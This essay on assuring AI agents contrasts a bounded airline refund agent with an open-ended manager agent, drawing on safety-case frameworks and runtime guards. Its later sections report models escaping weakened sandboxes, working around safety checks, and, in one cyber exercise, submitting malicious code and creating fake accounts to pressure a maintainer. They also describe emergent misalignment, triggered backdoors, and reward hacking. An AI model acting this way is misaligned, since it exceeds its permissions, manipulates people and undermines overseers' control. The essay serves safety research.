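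According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), all later guarantees lapse once a system leaves its certified domain, even if it is physically able to continue. For instance, a hospital robot might be able to get through a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it to be there. A system that leaves its domain has to enter a state that minimizes risk.

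Operational design domains are hard to define. Experts traditionally write them by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds the probability of each condition to the definition, so that tests can match real use.

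The refund agent's domain could be defined as written requests for refunds of up to 500 euros on tickets the airline sold directly. The airline can use years of records to check these limits and estimate how often each kind of request occurs. A short program can read the amount and seller from the booking and send any request outside the domain to staff.

"The airline's customer business" is too broad to serve as the manager agent's domain because it excludes almost nothing that could go wrong. The airline could instead allow the agent to work only while fuel costs between 600 and 900 euros a tonne and no major rival has collapsed. But then someone has to take over when either condition fails. The airline can't stop the way a car can often pull over, because it has to charge some fare every day. It could keep a team of human managers ready and freeze fares for a few hours during the handover.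 This would make the domain workable, but the team would be expensive and would need enough regular practice to know the business.

### Guards and what they can see

A guard checks a system's actions while it runs and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. This lets engineers use a component they don't fully trust, as long as they can trust the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a certain area. An opaque AI can fly it, while a navigation system checks its position and a guidance system takes over if it strays. Engineers can assure both of these conventional systems by ordinary methods.

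A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to locate other people. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software to track her would not have helped.

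Designers can give the guard its own simpler sensors, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Such a guard is easier to assure, but it is crude and misses some dangers. The American Automobile Association tested current automatic braking systems and found that they were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but didn't help with sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several guards, each specialised for a situation such as motorway driving or heavy traffic.

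Nuclear plants use several layers of protection. The normal control system runs the plant, and a second system intervenes if conditions approach a safety limit. If both fail, a third shuts the reactor down. Engineers hold the shutdown system to the highest standard, but the second system prevents some emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

The refund agent's payment program is a good safeguard because the airline's own records contain all the information it needs. But those records don't show who is writing, so the program gives little protection against a fraudster who has the right booking reference and name.

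A defender of open-ended systems might argue that a safety monitor doesn't need complete information about the system it protects. A few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow are enough to keep a reactor safe, without a detailed view of its core. Similarly, the airline could track the manager agent's weekly bookings, complaints and cash, and return control to the board if any of them crosses a limit.

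Such limits would probably prevent some disasters. For the reactor, however, engineers know from physics that the core is safe while the measurements stay within their limits, and that they can shut it down in time if a measurement crosses one. Nobody has a comparable theory for an airline. Bookings may not fall until months after the mistake that caused the drop, and the total would hardly change if patients could no longer afford the island flight.

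Guards and stated domains are becoming accepted practice for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists "validated deployment" and "runtime assurance" among ten principles for managing agents. It adds that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

### Two safety cases side by side

Suppose the airline drafts a safety case for each agent before deployment. The main claim in the refund agent's case is that the agent is acceptably safe for settling written refund requests at this airline. The main claim in the manager agent's case is that the agent is acceptably safe for running the customer business for a year. The table shows the evidence the airline could offer for the supporting claims.

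| Supporting claim | Refund agent | Manager agent |
|---|---|---|
| The airline has described the agent's surroundings | Booking records, fare rules, past requests | Data on current customers and rivals; no evidence about markets the agent has yet to enter |
| The airline has found the serious hazards | Analysis of each output | Known failings of human managers; no evidence about work the agent has yet to choose |
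| The safety requirements deal with each hazard | Review of the nine clauses against the list of hazards | No evidence where directors disagree about what is acceptable |
| Spending stays within the limit | Proof about the payment program | Proof about the signing program |
| Customers' data stay private | Access controls, tests of replies | Access controls, a proof with each change to the website |
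| Harmful decisions are rare enough | 300,000 replayed requests | No evidence from real years, only from simulated ones |
| The agent hands over safely outside its domain | Program checks, staff on duty | No evidence unless the airline sets a narrower domain and keeps managers ready |
| The evidence will still apply next month | Frozen model, rules and software | No evidence, because the agent changes its own notes, rules and code |

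"No evidence" means that the airline cannot support that claim before the agent starts work, not that the claim is false. The manager agent might make excellent decisions all year. The evidence on spending and data access is similar for both agents because those claims are mostly about the airline's own programs. The refund agent's evidence also has weaknesses. For example, replayed requests contain little skilled fraud, and all of the evidence assumes that the agent will only settle refunds.

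An airline that hired a human commercial director would leave many of the same gaps, but no regulator would ask it for a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the security expert Bruce Schneier's distinction between two kinds of trust, which helps to explain why. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend's character and motives, and they trust the postal service because it works under rules, management and law. The airline's board trusts a human director in both ways, because it can judge the director's character and the director can lose the job or go to prison.

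Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first kind of trust inappropriate for AI, however friendly the AI seems, because nobody has technical grounds for predicting when the restraints trained into a model will fail. They accept only the kind of trust people place in well-engineered technology. If they are right, the manager agent needs evidence that a human director would not need. Their view may be too strict if researchers learn to assess a model's motives reliably, but the airline couldn't rely on such a method today.

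### Safety cases for general models

Some researchers and developers write safety cases for general models all the same. The most comprehensive proposal is the BIG argument by Habli and colleagues at the University of York. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They intend it for narrow and general AI alike, and it has several layers:

- The ethical argument covers who benefits, who bears the risks and how the system affects people's freedom to decide for themselves.
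- The system argument covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who work with it.
- The model argument covers the AI model inside it, with separate versions for models trained for one purpose and for general models.

The system argument claims that a system is safe enough both inside and outside its defined operating context. In one example, a satellite that looks for wildfires has to find 95 per cent of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It also must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The developers could write these requirements because they knew who would use the alerts and what would happen if one was late.

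Another example is an AI that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose can be dangerous. Doctors made large changes in 3 per cent of cases, while the AI would have made them in 35 per cent. After the developers changed its training to penalise such changes, the figure fell to 8 per cent. They could fix this because they had traced a known danger to patients to a particular fault in training.

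All the worked examples of this kind are about specific functions. For general models, Habli and colleagues adapt a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, which covers catastrophic risks and offers four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
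| Control | It could, but safeguards would prevent it | Whether the safeguards hold against a more capable model |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it would behave well without safeguards | How anyone can check this in an opaque model |
| Credible advisers | Other AI systems that deserve trust judge it safe | Why those systems deserve trust |

An inability argument doesn't depend on how people will use the model. If the model behind the airline agents can't design a dangerous virus, it can't do so whether it is settling refunds or setting fares. The argument is therefore no harder to make for the open-ended agent than for the task-bounded one, as long as neither has tools that add the missing ability. But a model that can't cause a catastrophe could still ruin the airline or overcharge a million people. Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve.

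Habli and colleagues note that research on such arguments is at an early stage and that nobody has yet scrutinised it independently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for companies that use other developers' models. Classical safety cases assume the system stays the same after certification, but the developer of a general model may update it without telling the airline.

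OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

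In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company confines the model to a closed test environment. While staff use it, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

A safety case for a single stage, such as training, would have some of the context that a general model otherwise lacks. "This model can't reach the internet during this training run" is a claim about a specific system in a specific place, even if the model could do almost anything. The context is much less specific after release, when customers may use the model to run an airline or write a novel. A safety case from OpenAI might support an airline's claims about misuse of the model, but it couldn't show that a refund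 agent built on the model applies the airline's fare rules correctly.

### Whether a system can be safe for any use

Under the British defence standard's definition, a safety case has to name an application and an environment, so its main claim can't be "safe for any use." Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety makes sense only for a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. If a model writes "Her flight lands at 18:40," the sentence is helpful to the passenger's family but dangerous if it reaches a stalker, so nobody can tell from the output alone whether it is safe.

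Other claims can hold for every use, such as that a model can't perform a certain dangerous task or doesn't hide its behaviour during tests. Habli and colleagues recommend that developers show with high confidence that general models lack such abilities and habits, without calling the models safe or unsafe. They would have developers assess safety once they know where the models will be used. The BIG argument therefore conflicts less with the fifth premise than its broad scope suggests.

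Aviation treats software similarly. The American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. It also expects the software, like the metal, to be of good general quality. Claims about a general model could play the same part in the airline's safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby add that general tools should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application, because so many applications depend on them.

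Engineers sometimes show that a system is safe under a wide range of conditions without knowing which will occur. The designers of a nuclear plant choose the worst events it has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that it survives them. A similar list for a general model would support a broad safety claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect that it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI. Tsunamis can be ranked by size, but tasks as different as refunds, fare-setting and medical advice have no similar scale.

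The manager agent's safety case needs to claim much less, since the agent works for one airline for one year. The airline could also write the case a month at a time, because Habli and colleagues think developers should keep updating safety cases as they learn more. Before each month, the agent would list its planned activities and staff would analyse their hazards, and the agent couldn't start anything that wasn't on the list. The airline would then know the application and much of the environment for as long as each case lasted. But if a rival collapsed mid-month and stranded thousands of passengers, the agent would have to wait for a new safety case before it could organise extra flights for them.

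## Whether a system built on a general model stays within its task

All five premises depend on the assumption that the refund agent will only settle refunds. If it might do something else, the nine clauses, the 300,000 replayed requests and the proof about the payment program cover only part of what could go wrong. The general model inside the agent can also write software, argue a case and plan a project, and the airline didn't remove those abilities by assigning it to refunds.

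### Four things that can be bounded

People may call an AI task-bounded because of a limit on its instruction, permissions, abilities, or the goal it actually pursues. A limit on one doesn't imply a limit on the others. A locksmith called to open one door, for example, has a bounded instruction but the ability to open every door in the street.

| What is bounded | What this means for the refund agent | Evidence that would show it |
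|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Its orders are to settle one request and stop | The text of the orders |
| Permissions | It can read a few records, write to passengers and propose a payment | Inspection of its access, proofs about the payment program, attempts to get around both |
| Ability | It couldn't write software or talk people into things even if it tried | Determined attempts to bring those abilities out, including extra training |
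| Goal | Whatever it works towards ends with the case | No agreed method |

The airline can establish the first two mostly through ordinary engineering. Ability is harder to establish, because a model that never writes software at the refund desk may have had no occasion to. Testers have to try to make it write software, and if they fail, a more thorough attempt might still succeed.

The system's goal is the hardest thing to verify. Arbital's *Limited AGI* uses "taskishness" to describe an AI that only wants or tries to do a bounded amount, at every level of its internal organisation. Suppose two refund agents give identical answers to every request. One aims only to settle the current case, while the other settles refunds well in order to get more tools, which airlines give to agents that perform well. Their logs would look the same until the second agent got the tools. The second agent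 could keep its goal even without memory between cases, because the goal would be in the model's parameters and so present at the start of every case.

Developers offer indirect evidence about their models' goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is very unlikely. It draws on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. Among the limitations, it lists forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts and may be harder to find than the company expects. Such misalignment could, for example, appear when a model manages an airline for a year but not when it handles the airline's refunds.

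### The parts nobody asked for

Aviation engineers use the term "innocuity" for the requirement that a system's unrequested parts have no unacceptable effect. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), NASA's Michael Holloway describes it alongside two other requirements, which correspond roughly to validation and verification.

Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers remove code that serves no requirement. If they keep code that a particular aircraft won't use, they have to show that it can't run by accident. Developers can do both for a library of trigonometric functions, because they can see where each function begins and which parts of the program call it. A general model has no such boundaries, since the same parameters produce both a refusal and a working computer program.

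The airline can still isolate some abilities. The refund agent may know how to write software, but it has no tool to run any, so the ability is much like code that nothing calls. (A program in its reply to a passenger would do nothing unless the passenger ran it.)

Persuasion is different because it needs only the text that the agent already has to send. Suppose the airline owes a passenger 400 euros, and the agent convinces her that the claim will take months and probably fail, so she withdraws it. The payment program has nothing to block, and the records show that the passenger closed the case herself. The agent could also slant its notes when it passes a doubtful case to staff. To argue for innocuity, the airline would need evidence about how the agent behaves. It could compare how often passengers with valid claims withdraw them after dealing with the agent and after dealing with staff.

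Companies have faced a milder form of this problem when using off-the-shelf software in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers call some of this software "software of uncertain pedigree", and that their own approach to AI, which relies on guards, closely resembles the methods developed for it.

### Removing abilities

If the airline could buy a model that understood refunds and little else, most of the innocuity problem would disappear. Arbital explains that such a model is hard to make because a general AI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers can't set its ability in each to a different level.

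*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports that, in an artificial task where some skills build on others, networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of problems to learn a narrow skill. Training a network only on its intended task may therefore fail. The researchers also tried to extract narrow models from general ones by deleting parts. They often couldn't cleanly separate the skills they wanted from the rest of the model, although deletion could still work better than training a small model to imitate the large one.

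Another method, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested models that had apparently lost hazardous knowledge. With one leading unlearning method, training the model on ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge. The method had hidden the knowledge more than removed it, and a test consisting only of questions would not have revealed this.

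Keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

This is good evidence that developers can limit some kinds of knowledge, but it helps the airline less than it might seem to. A filter can recognise texts about virology, whereas persuasion appears in letters, novels, reviews and most of the other text from which a model learns to write. The refund agent also needs some ability to persuade, because explaining a refusal so that an angry passenger accepts it is a form of persuasion.

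Developers often leave an ability in place and restrict its use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request in these fields, an older model answers instead. Because the underlying model still has the restricted abilities, an argument that Fable is safe in these fields has to be about the safeguards.

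### Whether models respect the limits they meet

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when a sandbox is faulty. The models get routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something just outside that would help them finish. The test covers 26 environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The models were never told that they could leave.

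The newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Reaching outside is not always serious, so the researchers also counted cases where a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The newest models did this in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. In a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1 per cent of the time.

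All of these jobs were bounded, so giving the models a bounded task was not enough to keep their methods within bounds. The newer models improved a lot, though, and the rates should be much lower in ordinary work because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better. Without knowing the cause, the airline can't be sure that the next model will keep the improvement.

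The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models reached outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its boundaries made every model 68 to 96 per cent less likely to do so. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Cutting passages that granted broad authority over the computer or asked for a thorough search and an account of it lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

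This result bears directly on the comparison between the two airline agents, because the models and sandboxes stayed the same while the instructions changed. The manager agent's instruction gives it broad authority. The refund agent's instructions could include the six rules without making it less useful. But authority over one computer for one task is far narrower than authority over a business for a year, and the result doesn't separate the effect of authority from the effect of an order to search thoroughly.

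In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a task with a very clear end point. It had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

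The refund agent needs neither software skills nor persuasion, but here a model used both to pursue a bounded task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. An airline therefore can't establish that an agent will respect a limit by asking whether it understands the limit.

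*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports reassuring evidence. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used a model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the four incidents of unauthorised access that it already knew about, and no others as severe. All four happened in cybersecurity tests by one partner, where the model had been told it had no internet access but a faulty set-up gave it access. The search did not include AISI's tests, and a scan for internet addresses wouldn't detect a system that talked a passenger out of a refund.

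Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company supports the same conclusion. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, or launched other agents with the checks off. In these cases it was trying to finish the user's task, and the company could detect no independent goal. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, with one completion per case, the refund agent would do this in 20 of its 200,000 cases a year. An agent with a bounded goal can thus exceed its permissions in trying to achieve it.

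### Narrow training with broad effects

The airline might try to make the model more specialised by training it further on past refund decisions. Such training, called fine-tuning, can also change behaviour it was not meant to change.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

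The broad effect didn't come from the code alone. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a computer security class, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned. Apparently the original model had learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code without being asked. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. The resulting model misbehaved when the trigger was present and otherwise seemed normal, so tests without the trigger would have missed the misbehavior.

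Later work suggests that the broad change may be easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine.

These experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show that fine-tuning on decent refund decisions would do damage. But if an airline's staff used to reject valid claims in the hope that passengers would give up, a model fine-tuned on their decisions could learn to reject valid claims, or to cheat customers more generally. The airline would have to test the model well outside refunds to find out, but a team that believes it has built a refund specialist has little reason to.

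### When a tool starts to look like an agent

Another way to keep an AI bounded is to have it only give advice and let people take the actions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool calculates the best action and shows the result, whereas an agent would carry the action out. Karnofsky argued that such a tool has no overall aim and so no reason to trick anyone.

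Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that a strong enough search process brings back much of the danger. The search may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. He describes an experiment in which an automated search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. A powerful search may also have to plan which data to gather and how to use its computing power. The program is then choosing ways to reach a goal, and more computing power or fewer interruptions would help with nearly any goal.

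A powerful search alone doesn't make a system leave its task. Google Maps compares a vast number of routes, but it can only choose among routes. The danger grows with the range of things the search can select, and it also depends on how the search scores them. Suppose an airline's AI fare adviser scores each plan by the profit it would bring if the board adopted it. A good plan that sounds terrible would still score well, and making it more persuasive wouldn't raise its score. If the adviser instead scores its reports by the profit that follows once the board has read them, manipulating the board can raise the score. With a general model, engineers can't easily tell which scoring rule it has learned, because training doesn't leave a rule they can read and both versions produce text.

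Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that the most valuable tasks, those on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, require planning towards outcomes. A person can order a cake by listing every step or by asking for a cake, but nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer, so the request has to name the outcome. The obstacles will be new and varied, so the AI can't have memorised a response to each and has to work out strategies as it goes. A good strategy is one that still leads to the outcome. They conclude that an AI able to do such work will behave approximately as if it were choosing actions for their results.

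If they are right, "cure cancer" is a bounded instruction that requires open-ended planning. Their argument doesn't apply to the refund agent, because the airline can describe that agent's steps almost completely. It does apply to the manager agent, even though running an airline's customer business is far easier than curing cancer.

The argument is strongest for work that involves many people and resources over a long time. Some difficult science can now be done in smaller jobs. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that had proved too laborious for physicists in 2003. The task was new and outcome-oriented, but the model didn't have to hire anyone, buy anything or win an argument. A model may plan hard within such a job and have little opportunity to do harm outside it. Gillen and Barnett could answer that the model would still have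 the ability to plan, and that only its permissions would prevent it from using that ability more widely.

Anthony Aguirre's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, argues against combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability in one AI. It considers systems with one of these properties the least problematic, and systems with two useful but in need of major efforts to manage. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by forgoing systems with all three. Existing physicists and biologists can make faster progress with powerful tools than they do now, though cures would take longer than with a fully general AI.

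Aguirre also says control would require people to stay centrally involved in important decisions and, where a system acts alone, something to guarantee the limits of its actions. By a guarantee he means "a number characterizing the probability of something happening", with a reason to believe the number. The airline could supply such a number for the claim that the refund agent never pays more than 500 euros, but it has none for the claim that the agent never manipulates a passenger. Aguirre answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful tools.

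His proposal avoids the tasks Gillen and Barnett describe, or leaves the long-range planning to people, rather than refuting their argument. It therefore depends on people keeping to those limits. An airline whose fare adviser waits three days for approval of its plans will lose business to a rival whose agent acts at once, which gives the airline's board a reason to drop the approval step.

### Broad ability from many bounded services

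In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a way to get broad ability without a single broad agent. He observed that AI development produces services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate, another design circuits, and another find faults in the designs. Together, these services could eventually do everything a general AI could, including develop new services, an arrangement Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. Some might far exceed human ability, but none would need a lasting goal of its own.

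The airline could replace the manager agent with three services, one to forecast demand, one to propose fares and one to place advertisements. Each would finish its job every night, and testers could check it much as they check the refund agent.

Now suppose the forecaster predicts a weak winter on the island route. The fare service raises fares to cover the fixed cost of each flight, and the advertising service moves its budget to routes with better prospects. Fewer people book, so the next forecast is lower, and fares rise again. Every service has met its specification, but by spring their combined effect has made the route look hopeless, which nobody asked any of them to do. The combined system runs all year, and its work has no defined end.

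Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each work correctly. Their examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2008 banking collapse, though some of their examples also involved a faulty component. They trace many such failures to engineers who drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Engineers can test some of these interactions. Twenty services form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, but the spiral on the island route also takes several rounds to develop, so a test of one night's work would not reveal it.

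Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, provided people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. The main advantage of services over the manager agent is that people can do this. Forecasts and fares are numbers passed between programs, so engineers can record them, set limits on them and look for spirals. The manager agent's reasons for raising the same fare are inside an opaque model. The advantage shrinks if the services exchange long notes in ordinary language, and shrinks further if they all run on the same general model, because they may then share the same flaw.

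So the objection shows that a system made of bounded services isn't necessarily bounded. But the services could still be easier to verify than one open-ended agent if the connections between them stay simple enough to inspect.

### Whether good character generalises

The research on narrow training can also support a more hopeful view. If 6,000 bad examples in one field can spoil a model's behaviour in others, good training might spread just as widely. Developers could then give a model a sound character, perhaps with a written constitution, and trust it in situations nobody tested. One broad system might be easier to trust than many narrow ones that have no concept of why cheating a passenger is wrong.

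Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified patterns inside a model that resembled different characters, including a "toxic persona" whose activity predicted broad misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. If something like a character governs conduct across many fields, tests in one field are evidence about the others. This would help most with the manager agent, because much of its work is beyond what testers can try.

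The number of systems also affects the risk. Suppose an airline needs 50 functions, and any AI it buys has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If it buys 50 separate systems whose flaws are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only one function. If it buys one broad system, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 50 functions are affected. The expected number of flawed functions is 0.5 in both cases. The airline can spend its whole testing budget on the broad system, but a flaw that testing misses would affect every function.

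That advantage is real only if good behaviour in tests carries over to other work, and there is direct evidence that it may not. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Learning to cheat also led it to worse behaviour, such as sabotage. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, which seems to have stopped it from drawing wider conclusions about itself.

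Bad behaviour therefore spread from one field to others, but the remedy worked only where the researchers had applied it. A tester who judged this model's character from its conversations would have misjudged how it behaved when working. Tests of character also depend on the model not treating them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has given little indication of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

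Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of positions on how much an assurance argument may rely on the AI itself, from depending entirely on what surrounds the model to trusting the model fully to behave well. The airline needs to trust the model very little with the refund agent's payments, because a short program controls them whatever the model's character. It has to place some trust in the model to be honest with passengers, but it can check this within weeks by counting withdrawn claims and rereading the messages that led to them. For the manager agent's fares, contracts and redundancies, the airline would have to rely almost entirely on the model, and the evidence that the model deserved this trust might take the whole year to arrive.
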